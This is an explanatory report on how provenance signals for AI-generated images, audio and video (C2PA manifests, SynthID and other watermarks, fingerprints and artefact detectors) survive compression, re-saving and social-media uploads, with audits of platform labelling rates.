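# Whether provenance signals for AI outputs survive ordinary transmission

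## Provenance signals, transmission channels and measures of survival

A provenance signal is anything carried by a piece of content, or computed from it, that helps establish where the content came from. Companies that run AI generators add such signals to images, audio, video and text so that a platform, an editor or an ordinary recipient can later check whether a machine made them. A transmission channel is all the steps that the content goes through between its maker and its recipient, such as an upload, a round of compression or a phone call. Most of these steps rewrite the content, which can weaken or remove the signal.

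In the European Union, companies that offer generative AI must mark what their systems produce, so that software can read the mark and recognise the content as artificial. This duty comes from Article 50(2) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which also expects the marks to be as robust as current technology allows. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) note in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that the duty took effect on 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before August, and that the Act names neither a technique nor a threshold. The law therefore leaves open how much loss is tolerable and how to measure it.

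### One picture, four kinds of signal

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, recorded the provenance signals in AI-generated images before upload. A default ChatGPT image had signed metadata and an invisible watermark, but no visible mark. A Meta AI image had a plain metadata tag, but neither signed metadata nor the watermark the study tested for. An image from Grok, xAI's chatbot, had signed metadata but not that watermark.

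The signed metadata follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. It consists of a manifest that records the picture's origin and edits, which apps show to users as Content Credentials. Older metadata formats such as Exif hold similar facts, but anyone can edit them without leaving a trace. A digital signature protects the C2PA manifest, and a cryptographic link called a hard binding ties it to the file's exact data. No other signal gives a checker as much information. However, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), states that a valid manifest does not prove that the content is true, and that a reader has to decide whether to trust the signer.

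A watermark sits in the picture itself. The one in the ChatGPT file belongs to SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the family's image system. After the generator has finished, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixel values very slightly, and a matching decoder later checks for the change. The pair is trained so that the decoder can still find the mark after random everyday alterations, with a limit on how far the marked picture may differ from the original. The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits such as an identifier. The version that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Invisibility, robustness and payload size trade off against one another, so a designer who wants more bits, or a mark that withstands rougher handling, has to accept a more visible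 pattern. Watermarks in AI output are meant to last, unlike fragile watermarks, which are designed to break at any small change and so reveal tampering.

Fingerprinting leaves the image unchanged. The company computes a short code from the image and stores it in a registry. To check a copy, someone computes its code and searches the registry for a match. Young and colleagues distinguish hard hashes, which match only identical files, from soft hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same after minor edits. pHash, a classical soft hash, measures the strength of each of a set of coarse light-and-dark patterns in the image, then records a one or a zero for each pattern depending on whether its strength is above the median. Compression barely changes coarse patterns, so a compressed copy's code differs from the original's in only a few bits. Fingerprinting works only if somebody registered the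 original image's code.

An artefact detector is a classifier that looks for traces a generator leaves by accident. It needs no preparation by the generator's owner, so it can catch output from developers who never agreed to mark anything. Many image generators compose a picture in a compact internal form, then expand it into pixels with part of a network called an autoencoder. The expansion leaves regularities that a trained classifier can detect. *Déjà VAE* (2026) examines detectors of this type. Gowal and colleagues caution that detecting AI content differs from establishing provenance. Even a detector that never erred might not identify which model made the picture, or for whom.

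When the user copies the picture and pastes it into the chat, the app writes a new, smaller file. The manifest either stays with the old file or carries over to the new one but no longer matches it. The watermark is still in the pixels, though weaker. A soft fingerprint may have changed by a few bits, and new compression traces now cover the generator's accidental traces. Someone who checks the picture may get the result "nothing found", which is also the result for a photograph that never carried a signal. Such a loss is a silent failure, because it produces no error and looks like the ordinary absence of a signal.

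### What the channel does to a picture

Social networks process images in broadly similar ways. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), which draws on earlier research into Facebook, they usually convert an image's format, resize it, enhance it and then compress it as a JPEG, at a quality that depends on the required transmission speed.

Whether a mark survives JPEG compression can depend on where in the image data it is placed. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, which range from a flat tone to very fine texture. It records the strength of each pattern as a number called a coefficient. This description loses almost nothing until quantisation, when the encoder divides each coefficient by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same step but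 cannot undo the rounding.

The steps are larger for fine detail, which the eye hardly notices. In the example table for brightness that CCITT (1992), the standards body behind JPEG, printed with the standard, one of the coarse patterns has a step of 10 and the finest pattern has a step of 99. Common JPEG software uses this table unchanged at quality 50 and halves the steps at quality 75. Take a watermark that adds 4 to a coefficient:

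| Quantisation step | Coefficient without and with the mark | Value after decoding, without and with the mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 and 27 | 20 and 30 | The difference survives, and grows |
| 10 | 20 and 24 | 20 and 20 | The difference vanishes |
| 99 | 12 and 16 | 0 and 0 | The difference vanishes |
| 5 | 20 and 24 | 20 and 25 | The difference survives |

With a step of 10, values from 15 to 25 round to 20, and values from 25 to 35 round to 30. A change from 23 to 27 survives because it crosses the boundary at 25, but an equally large change from 20 to 24 is lost. At quality 75, the change from 20 to 24 does cross a boundary, so a watermark can survive one service and fail in another that compresses more heavily, even though the two copies look alike on a phone.

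A single coefficient is therefore an unreliable place to store a bit. If the coefficients are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, adding 4 to each when the step is 10 moves 40% of them across a boundary. Each of those changes by 10 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 4. A decoder that combines evidence from many coefficients can thus read a bit even though most of the individual changes have disappeared. This averaging fails for the finest detail, where the encoder rounds a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds 49.5. Most of these coefficients in ordinary photographs are far smaller, so nearly all become zero with or without the watermark. To survive compression, a watermark has to be in coarser patterns, where people see changes more easily.

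Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, which removes detail finer than the new grid and moves what remains to new positions. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged but discards part of the signal, so a crop that keeps half of each side keeps only a quarter of the area. It also shifts the origin, so a decoder may look for the pattern in the wrong place and the next JPEG encoder divides the image into different blocks. Compressing a file again with the same blocks and rounding steps changes little, but a crop between saves or a new quality setting does more damage because the encoder rounds the values afresh.

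### Sound, video, screens and the clipboard

Video codecs such as H.264 and H.265 also quantise, but first they predict each frame from its neighbours and store only the difference. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that this prediction, together with coarse quantisation, can weaken faint additions to the picture. A watermark decoder can recover some of the loss by combining its readings from all the frames of a clip. The common audio formats MP3 and AAC use few bits for sounds masked by louder ones, which are attractive places for an inaudible watermark. A traditional phone line is harsher because it takes 8,000 samples a second and so cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. A watermark that lies wholly above that limit is lost.

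A screenshot is a new image of what the display was showing, at the display's resolution, often with buttons and captions around it. It does not carry over the original file's metadata. Photographing a screen or projection recaptures the picture through a lens, which reduces resolution and colour fidelity and can distort the geometry. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) rephotographed 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images from screens and projections, using various cameras.

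Copying and pasting an image often transfers the pixels, which the receiving app saves in a new file. Copying and pasting text transfers the characters, so a watermark in the choice of words survives, but any record in the document file is lost. Translation and transcription replace or reconstruct the words.

Real files often go through several of these steps in a row. *Bridging the Gap* also sent its images between two and six times through eight services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Tinder, to imitate uses ranging from a private message to a repeatedly forwarded news picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues instead simulate a chain on their own machines by shrinking the image, compressing it as a JPEG at quality 70 and cropping it to 90 per cent. The simulation is repeatable and lets a researcher find out which step damaged the signal, but real platforms may process files differently.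 A test on live services shows what they actually do, but only on the day of the test and by the route the testers chose.

The route an image takes through a platform can greatly affect whether a signal survives. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a paper on tracing images to the model that generated them, describes copying and pasting images into WeChat and expressly excludes the app's "File" and "Original" modes. The Facebook images were retrieved through the function that lets users download their own data, which may not return the same file that a friend sees in the feed. A claim that a signal "survives WeChat" is therefore too loose to check unless it specifies the sending mode, the retrieval method and the date.

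Even one round of mild processing can affect detection more than the feature a test was designed to study. When *Déjà VAE* removed a giveaway from a set of generated images, their difference in size and shape from real ones, detection rates fell. A control run that only resized the images once more and saved them as JPEGs at quality 75 showed that this handling accounted for most of every detector's drop.

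### Ordinary change and deliberate removal

Ordinary transmission changes a file without regard to the signal. An app compresses a picture to save bandwidth, and a user crops it to remove a stray thumb. Someone trying to remove the signal searches for a change that defeats the checker. An attacker can crop a picture too, so the distinction lies in how someone chose the change. Gowal and colleagues express this difference mathematically, treating robustness as an average over random transformations of reasonable strength and security as the worst case an adversary can find.

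Good average results do not carry over to the worst case. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier work in which small, calculated pixel changes evaded watermark detection while altering the image less visibly than JPEG compression or blurring. Visible damage is therefore a poor guide to how much a signal has degraded. They also cite a proof that regeneration, in which an attacker adds noise and has a model reconstruct the image, removes invisible pixel-level watermarks. They acknowledge that their own watermark tests cover only routine processing.

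Conversely, a laboratory attack that erases a watermark is not evidence that an upload erases it. AI tools that "enhance" photographs fall between the two, since they may rebuild an image much as a regeneration attack does, even if the user has never heard of watermarks.

Measured survival depends on which ordinary transformations are tested. The SynthID team chose 30 basic ones because anyone with a phone can apply them and the content stays recognisable. It warns against testing each at a single fixed strength, because a neural network may be robust to a 90-degree rotation but not to one of a few degrees.

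### How to measure survival

Survival is simple to count for signed metadata, because a manifest either validates after transmission or does not. Checks for the other signals produce a score, such as a detector's confidence or the number of matching bits, and the checker reports a detection when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The checker's true-positive rate is the share of marked items, or of AI-generated items for an artefact detector, that it reports. Its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made items that it reports.

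True-positive and false-positive rates mean little separately, since a checker that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. The usual practice is to fix a low false-positive rate, say one in a thousand, and measure how many marked items the checker still finds after each kind of processing. Gowal and colleagues insist on using the same threshold for every kind of processing. A deployed checker has one setting for all files, and studies that choose a new threshold for each transformation make watermarks look more robust than they are. Unmarked items should go through the same processing, because it can also affect the false-positive rate. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts*, the block edges left by JPEG compression often resemble the traces of a deepfake, so a detector that produces no false positives on pristine photographs may wrongly flag compressed ones.

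When a watermark has a payload, two more measures apply. Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the decoder reads correctly, and random guessing would average 0.5. Exact payload recovery is the share of items in which every bit is correct, after error correction if the scheme has any.

These measures can give very different results for the same files. Kazempourradi and colleagues took images watermarked with PixelSeal, an open watermark with a 256-bit payload, and compressed them at JPEG quality 75. At one of the weaker settings, the decoder read 98.8 per cent of the bits correctly, and every image had enough matching bits to confirm a payload that the checker already knew. Yet the decoder recovered all 256 bits from only 31.8 per cent of the images. An error rate of 1.2 per cent averages about three wrong bits per image, and one wrong bit is enough to spoil an identifier. If bit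 errors were independent, under 5 per cent of images (0.988^256) would have no errors. The real figure is higher because errors cluster in difficult images and leave others untouched.

Error correction can recover a watermark's data even when some bits are misread. TrustMark, another open watermark, sends 100 bits, of which 61 hold data and 35 correct errors. In the same test, one version had almost the same bit accuracy, 99.0 per cent, and recovered the exact data from 97.6 per cent of the images.

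An average can also conceal differences between images. A bit accuracy of 0.75 could mean that every image kept 192 of its 256 bits, in which case a checker can confirm a known payload in all of them but read an unknown one in none. It could also mean that half the images kept every bit and the other half did no better than chance. Exact recovery is the relevant measure for finding a lost record, though confirming a suspected source requires far fewer correct bits.

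### The expected-payload test

How many matching bits are enough to confirm a known payload? Suppose that an unmarked picture makes the decoder produce n random bits, each as likely to be one as zero. The chance that at least k of them agree with the expected payload by luck is

P(k, n) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. A payload of 32 bits is short enough to do by hand. There is one way to match all 32 bits, there are 32 ways to match exactly 31 and 496 ways to match exactly 30. That makes 529 favourable patterns out of about 4.3 billion, or roughly 1.2 in ten million. Kazempourradi and colleagues choose, for each payload size, the smallest k that keeps the chance at or below one in a million:

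| Payload bits (n) | Matches required (k) | Share of bits | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no k is strict enough | – | 1 in 65,536 even for a full match |
| 32 | 30 | 94% | 1.2 in 10 million |
| 100 | 74 | 74% | 8.3 in 10 million |
| 256 | 167 | 65% | 6.2 in 10 million |
| 1,024 | 589 | 58% | 8.3 in 10 million |

A checker who knows what payload to expect can still identify a long one beyond reasonable doubt after a third of its bits are lost. A 16-bit payload cannot meet the target false-match rate even when it arrives intact, and a service that screens millions of files would regularly see chance matches.

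The formula covers one expected payload. Comparing the decoded bits with N registered payloads multiplies the risk of a false match by up to N. With a million entries, the 256-bit test could falsely match up to 62 in 100 unmarked pictures, so such a registry needs a stricter k. Checkers who expect no particular payload must rely on the detector's own result, which can be much less reliable. TrustMark's error-correcting decoder reported a valid message in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version, because a random string of bits is quite often close enough to some valid message for the decoder to "repair" it. The same readings produced no false matches when 74 of 100 bits had to match.

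The formula's weakness is that it assumes bits are fair and independent. Gowal and colleagues hold that real decoders usually violate this assumption. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that PixelSeal's readings of unmarked images were close to the theoretical curve. The highest count in some 17,000 comparisons was 158 matches, still short of 167. But those comparisons reuse only 85 source images. By itself, a result of no false positives on 85 images shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 4.2 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take 3,688 images with no false positives. The SynthID team prefers to avoid the assumption of fair and independent bits, and sets its thresholds using a held-out collection of marked and unmarked images. That collection has to resemble the files the checker will receive, including their compression.

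## Signed metadata and how re-saving a file breaks it

The hard binding in a C2PA manifest is a hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes. A validator, the program that checks manifests, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A match is strong evidence that the file is unchanged, but ordinary compression changes the bytes, so the hashes no longer match even when the picture looks the same.

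### What the signature covers

In version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. C2PA (2026) published this version in January and has since released versions 2.4 and 2.5.

An assertion is a single statement about the file. The manifest of an AI-generated picture might have one assertion recording how the picture was made, one holding a thumbnail and one holding the hard binding. A standard manifest must have exactly one hard binding.

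The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and identifies the software that produced the claim. It separates "created" assertions, for which the signer is responsible, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere, such as a description a user typed. A valid signature therefore does not make the signer responsible for everything in the manifest.

The signer signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate that links the key to the signer's identity. An outside time-stamping authority can add a signed date.

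Changing even one byte of the picture changes its hash. A forger could write the new hash into the hard binding, but then that assertion would no longer match the hash recorded for it in the claim. Correcting the claim would invalidate the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one. A messaging app that compresses the picture to save data also changes its bytes, so the hard binding fails in the same way. C2PA intends the hard binding to match only one file, not other renditions of the same picture.

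### A hash inside the file it describes

In a JPEG, the manifest sits ahead of the image data, in segments called APP11. A file can't contain a hash of all its own bytes, since writing the hash would change them. The signing software therefore reserves space for the manifest, records its position and length, and hashes everything else. Then it fills in the hash and signs. If a JPEG of 500,000 bytes includes a manifest of 40,000 bytes, the hash covers the other 460,000.

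For JPEG and PNG files, C2PA prefers a variant that lists the file's segments by name and hashes them separately or in groups. With this variant, validation also fails if the file contains a segment that is not on the list. C2PA advises signers to include ordinary metadata such as Exif in the hash where possible. As a result, a photo organiser that adds a caption or a privacy tool that deletes the location can break the binding without changing any pixels.

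With a single hash, a player would have to download a whole video before checking it. The specification lets the signer divide a video into blocks and arrange their hashes in a tree, where each higher hash combines those below it. The player can then check each block as it arrives. If someone has trimmed the clip, the missing blocks count as a failure.

Version 2.3 also added a way to embed a manifest in plain text, as a run of invisible characters. If someone copies only part of the text, the validator must reject the manifest and should, if possible, report that the text appears to be part of a longer one. If an app deletes the invisible characters, the validator finds no manifest.

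### What a validator does

The validator first looks for a manifest inside the file. If it finds none, it can follow a web address in the file's XMP metadata (an older format), read a link that the web server sent with the download, or look for a file with the same name but the extension ".c2pa". A file can hold several manifests from successive edits, and the last one is the active manifest.

The validator checks the signature, traces the certificate to a list of trusted issuers, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and examines any earlier manifests. Finally, it hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the hard binding.

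C2PA assesses the manifest and the file separately. A manifest is "valid" if it follows the rules, its signature holds, and its certificate was in date and not known to be revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to a listed issuer. The file is valid only if its content also matches the manifest. A genuine manifest from a well-known AI company can therefore appear in a file that the company never signed.

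### Dropped manifests and failed ones

A validator's report on a re-saved file depends mainly on how the software handled metadata it didn't understand. If the software left the manifest out, the validator finds nothing and gives no sign that a manifest was lost. If the software copied the manifest into the changed file, the validator reports a mismatch.

| What happens to the file | The manifest afterwards | Result of a check |
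|---|---|---|
| Exact copy or renaming | Unchanged | Valid |
| Screenshot | The new file has none | Nothing found |
| Conversion to another format by software without C2PA support | Usually left behind | Nothing found |
| Resizing or compression that discards metadata | Gone | Nothing found |
| Resizing or compression that copies metadata | Old manifest, new image data | Mismatch |
| Edit and "save as" in software without C2PA support | Gone or copied, depending on the program | Nothing found or mismatch |
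| Edit in software with C2PA support switched on | A new manifest that refers to the old one | Valid |

The mismatches are certain because of how hashing works. Only testing can show whether a particular program discards or copies the manifest, and an update can change what the program does. Format conversion usually drops the manifest because each format stores it in a different place, and a converter that doesn't support the standard won't move it. Some formats, such as BMP, cannot hold an embedded manifest.

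Unlike "save as" in an image editor, "save as" in a web browser normally stores the file that the page received without encoding it again, but that may not be the file the user wants. Videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept their credentials when users saved them with the download button but lost them when users saved them through the browser's "save as". A likely explanation is that the page played a separate viewing copy that had no manifest. Comparing two ways of saving from the same service gives fair evidence that the saving method mattered, but it doesn't show what happens with other services or later versions of Sora.

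Evidence about uploads to ChatGPT is weaker. One user reported that images arrived without their manifests. The manifests could have been lost in the user's app, on OpenAI's servers, or on the way to the tool that looked for them. A single report is not enough to tell which, or how common the loss is.

A hash mismatch is at least a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. The hash changes whether a messaging app compressed the file or someone replaced a face in it. Under C2PA, a mismatch can also occur because the validator found a manifest that belongs to another file.

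The warning also doesn't always reach the user. C2PA recommends that apps not display data from invalid manifests or invalid files, and requires a warning if they do. If an app follows the recommendation by showing nothing, a failed manifest looks like a missing one. If a file other than a PDF contains two separate sets of manifests, perhaps because a program added one without removing the other, the validator must treat both as invalid and proceed as if it had found none. To learn whether a manifest is missing or invalid, a researcher has to read the validator's detailed output and inspect the file, because an app's badge may not show the difference.

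### Why services discard metadata

Many services lose manifests because of how image software works. A typical image library decodes a file into a grid of pixels, resizes the grid and writes a new file from it. The grid holds only pixels, so the manifest is lost unless developers write extra code to copy it into the new file. Even then, a manifest copied unchanged would not match the new file.

Some services delete metadata deliberately to protect users' privacy. A photograph's metadata can reveal where its owner lives and which camera took it. Manifests can contain the same details, and a thumbnail in an earlier manifest may show something the user has since cropped out. A service that deletes all metadata doesn't have to decide which fields are safe.

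Manifests also take up space. C2PA recommends that signing software initially reserve 25 kilobytes for the signature when it doesn't yet know the final size. That hardly matters in a photograph of several megabytes, but it would enlarge a 15-kilobyte preview to 40 kilobytes. A million views of the preview would add 25 gigabytes of traffic. C2PA's implementation guidance suggests compressing manifests that are large relative to the file.

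### How a service can keep the record

The simplest way to preserve a manifest is to deliver the original file unchanged. A service that needs a smaller version can validate the original, resize it, and sign a new manifest that contains a hash of the new file. The new manifest records the resizing and lists the original as the parent file. The service also copies the old manifest into the new file. Cloudflare, which delivers and resizes images for other websites, has supported Content Credentials since February 2025.

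When a re-saved file is signed again, the reader has to trust both signers. Suppose an AI company signed the original picture and a social network signed the smaller copy. A validator can still confirm the company's signature on the old manifest, but it can't check the old hash, because the original file is no longer there. The company's signature therefore shows that it signed some picture, but only the network's signature connects that picture to the one on the screen.

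C2PA also has an "update manifest", which adds information without a new hash. It is only for unchanged content, so a service that compresses uploads can't use it to transfer credentials to the compressed copy.

The privacy problem also has a partial solution. A service that adds its own manifest may remove individual assertions, such as the location, from earlier manifests as long as it records the removal. It may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding. The service can therefore delete a user's location and keep the record that an AI system made the picture. This takes more work than deleting all the metadata, because the service needs signing software, a certificate and a secure place for its private key.

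To save space, a service can store the manifest on a server and give only the manifest's address, either in the file's XMP metadata or in the web server's response. An address in the response isn't saved with the file, so it is lost when somebody forwards the picture. An address in the metadata stays with the file until a service strips it. If the address survives but the server is unreachable, the validator reports an error. Watermarks and fingerprints can also be used to find a stored manifest.

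### Failures in files that nobody re-saved

A manifest can also fail validation when the file has not changed, or pass when it has. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification, the validators and the programme that certifies products. Their methods included formal analysis, which uses mathematical models to search a protocol for flaws. They conclude that C2PA does not achieve its stated security goals and is not ready for uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

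The most awkward finding for archives is that signed metadata can stop validating even when the file has not changed. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. Under the specification, a manifest stops being valid when its certificate expires unless it has a trusted time-stamp, in which case the validator checks whether the certificate was in date when the stamp was issued.

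The time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing the signer signs refers to the time-stamp, so someone can remove or replace it without detection. Version 2.3 puts it in a part of the signature record that the signature does not cover. A file can therefore lose its time-stamp, still pass validation today, and fail when the certificate expires.

Validators can also disagree about the same file. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate. Adobe's Inspect tool nevertheless reported the signature as valid, while another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The specification allows validators to skip the online check for revoked certificates. It also forbids signing software to use downloadable lists of revoked certificates, and the stated reason is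 that such lists are large and slow. Golaszewski and colleagues want the check to be compulsory and argue that the lists protect privacy better than online queries do. Because tests of whether manifests survive an upload may give different results with different validators, a study should name the tool and its version.

The analysis also covers Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, which left location metadata out of the hash. This lets a service blank out the location without breaking the manifest, but it also lets anyone insert a false one. When the researchers did so, the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. Version 2.3 requires validators to note when a hash leaves out more than the manifest itself, but the note does not make validation fail.

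These demonstrations use individual files, so they prove that the failures can occur but not how often they do. The criticisms of the design are easier to verify, because anyone can read in version 2.3 that revocation checks are optional and that the signature does not cover the time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but found that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

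Seven months before the analysis appeared, C2PA (2025) published a paper answering common questions. In it, C2PA accepted that provenance is not always complete and that credentials do not judge whether content is true. It also stressed that it had built the system from established technologies, such as the certificates used across the web. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is sound, but they object to how the specification combines its components, an objection the earlier paper could not have answered.

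## What platforms strip, keep and label

A social network that receives an AI-generated picture may read its provenance signal, label the picture, and keep the signal in the copy that others download, but it can do any of these without the others. Field testers can easily confuse these steps because they see only the published post and the downloaded file. If no label appears, the platform may have missed the signal or read it without showing a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a driving force behind C2PA, told Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

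### One video on eight platforms

Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) and checked that its manifest listed OpenAI as the issuer and identified the video as made by generative AI. In October 2025 they posted it to eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn, using the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube showed a disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open.

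YouTube's label suggests its system read the manifest before discarding it, although a classifier could have produced the same label. The other seven platforms may also have read the manifest, but the test could not detect whether they did.

A single clip can show that stripping was widespread, but not how often any platform fails. Not every missing label broke a promise, because Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images. TikTok and LinkedIn, however, had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. The test also doesn't show whether Sora's invisible watermark survived, because OpenAI kept the detector for internal use at the time.

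### Why two platforms scored 67 per cent

Indicator's first audit, also published in October 2025, measured labelling on a larger scale. Over three weeks its journalists published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent of images. TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

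For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

LinkedIn and Pinterest scored the same but had opposite weaknesses. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* attributes these weaknesses to differences in the metadata that each generator wrote. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a vocabulary for stating how a picture was made. Meta AI wrote the relevant term as ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google wrote it inside C2PA manifests that followed different versions of the specification.

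LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the ordinary tag, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and missed Meta's output. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests, so it labelled only content from OpenAI and Meta. If each generator supplied about a third of the test items, each platform would label about two-thirds of them. A Google image could be labelled on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest even if its manifest reached both intact.

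Instagram appeared to read the ordinary tag but not C2PA. IPTC recommends that generators write both, which would have helped on every platform that read either one. Writing both would not protect the tag from a platform or app that deletes all metadata.

A platform's labelling rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of generators tested. If Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100 per cent.

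### What platforms say they check

Published policies give only a rough idea of what a platform will catch. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the rules of 40 platforms and found that nine said they look for signals embedded when the content was made: Behance, DeviantArt, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest also described classifiers for images without obvious markers.

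According to *Drowning in AI Slop*, by August 2026 TikTok and YouTube said they used C2PA metadata, while Instagram referred more loosely to industry-standard AI signals. X applied labels automatically but did not say how it chose the posts. All four platforms let users label their own posts, but X did not require it. Instagram required users to label realistic video and audio but not still images.

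### Seventeen files in September 2026

*Drowning in AI Slop* reports a test of output from ten generators, uploaded to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. The researchers asked each generator for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street, and got 17 files because some tools made only one of the two. They checked every file for signals, posted it publicly from an empty account with standard settings, and looked for an automatic label 24 hours later. Only the videos went to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent).

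| Generator | Machine-readable signals before upload | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Grok | Metadata, C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| OpenAI | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID, OpenAI's own signal | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Runway | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – |
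| CapCut | Metadata, C2PA | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Adobe | Metadata, C2PA | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Meta AI | Metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – |
| HappyHorse | Metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Kling AI | Metadata | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Luma | None | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |

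Platforms labelled 28 of 38 uploads from generators that attached C2PA manifests, the highest rate, and 6 of 14 from generators that wrote only ordinary metadata. The two groups of generators come from different companies, so the format may not explain the whole gap. TikTok says it reads manifests, but it did not label the ChatGPT image, which had one.

Instagram labelled all 11 uploads that had a manifest, compared with 15 of 105 in March. The files also contained ordinary AI metadata, so the labels don't show whether Instagram had started to read C2PA. The two audits also used different generators, so the difference in their results may not reflect progress.

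Results from single files are even weaker evidence. In March YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, but in September it did not label the one OpenAI video it received. YouTube may have changed its system, or the file may have differed, since it came from OpenAI's Playground, a testing page for developers.

YouTube labeled a Luma video and Instagram labeled a Luma image, although the team had found only a visible logo in each file and no machine-readable signal. YouTube says it also has an internal detection system, which could explain its label, but Instagram's label is harder to explain.

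None of these upload tests included genuine photographs, so they did not measure false positives. A platform that labelled every post would have scored 100 per cent. False positives matter to photographers, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal against an AI label on human-made work.

### How a label outlives the metadata

The September team also downloaded its posts and repeated the checks. Viewers could download Reels from Instagram, anything from TikTok and images from X. For YouTube, the team used the uploader's own tools, which may not supply the file a viewer would get. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect, such as SynthID.

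A platform can still label a post after deleting the file's metadata because it stores the label information in its own database. When a file arrives, the platform reads the manifest and records that the post contains AI content. It then compresses the file, which usually removes the manifest. Whenever someone opens the post, the app checks this record and displays the label beside the picture. If another user shares the post within the same platform, the app can check the same record.

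Downloading the picture breaks this connection because the new file contains the pixels but not the database entry. A second platform that relies on metadata will therefore show the picture without a label, even if the first platform did everything its policy promised. The second platform could still recognise a watermark in the pixels if the watermark survived both rounds of compression and the platform has the right detector and chooses to use it.

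TikTok wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, both as metadata and as C2PA data. Another platform that reads C2PA could detect the label, but the record would come from TikTok, not the original generator. The label also depends on TikTok recognizing the content as AI-generated. Among the other platforms, only YouTube included C2PA data in some downloads.

### Where labels get lost

Some files go unlabeled because the generator never added a mark, as with Luma's files. The version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers in 2025 also added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, although the consumer app added both. Knowing which generator made a file is therefore not enough to predict which signals it has.

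Indicator concluded that whether content was labeled depended on how it was created, which platform it was posted to and which device it was uploaded from. A phone app may shrink or convert a picture before sending it, in which case the platform's servers never receive the manifest. A website opened on a computer may send the file unchanged. To check for this difference, an auditor would have to upload the same file through both the app and the website and, ideally, capture what is sent each time. An auditor who uses only one device may attribute a loss that happened on the phone to the platform's servers.

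Platforms often process still images and video through different systems as well, so a platform's record with one is a poor guide to its record with the other. In September, TikTok labelled videos from Adobe and Kling but not their images. Across all four platforms, though, labelling rates were similar, at 20 of 32 videos and 16 of 27 images.

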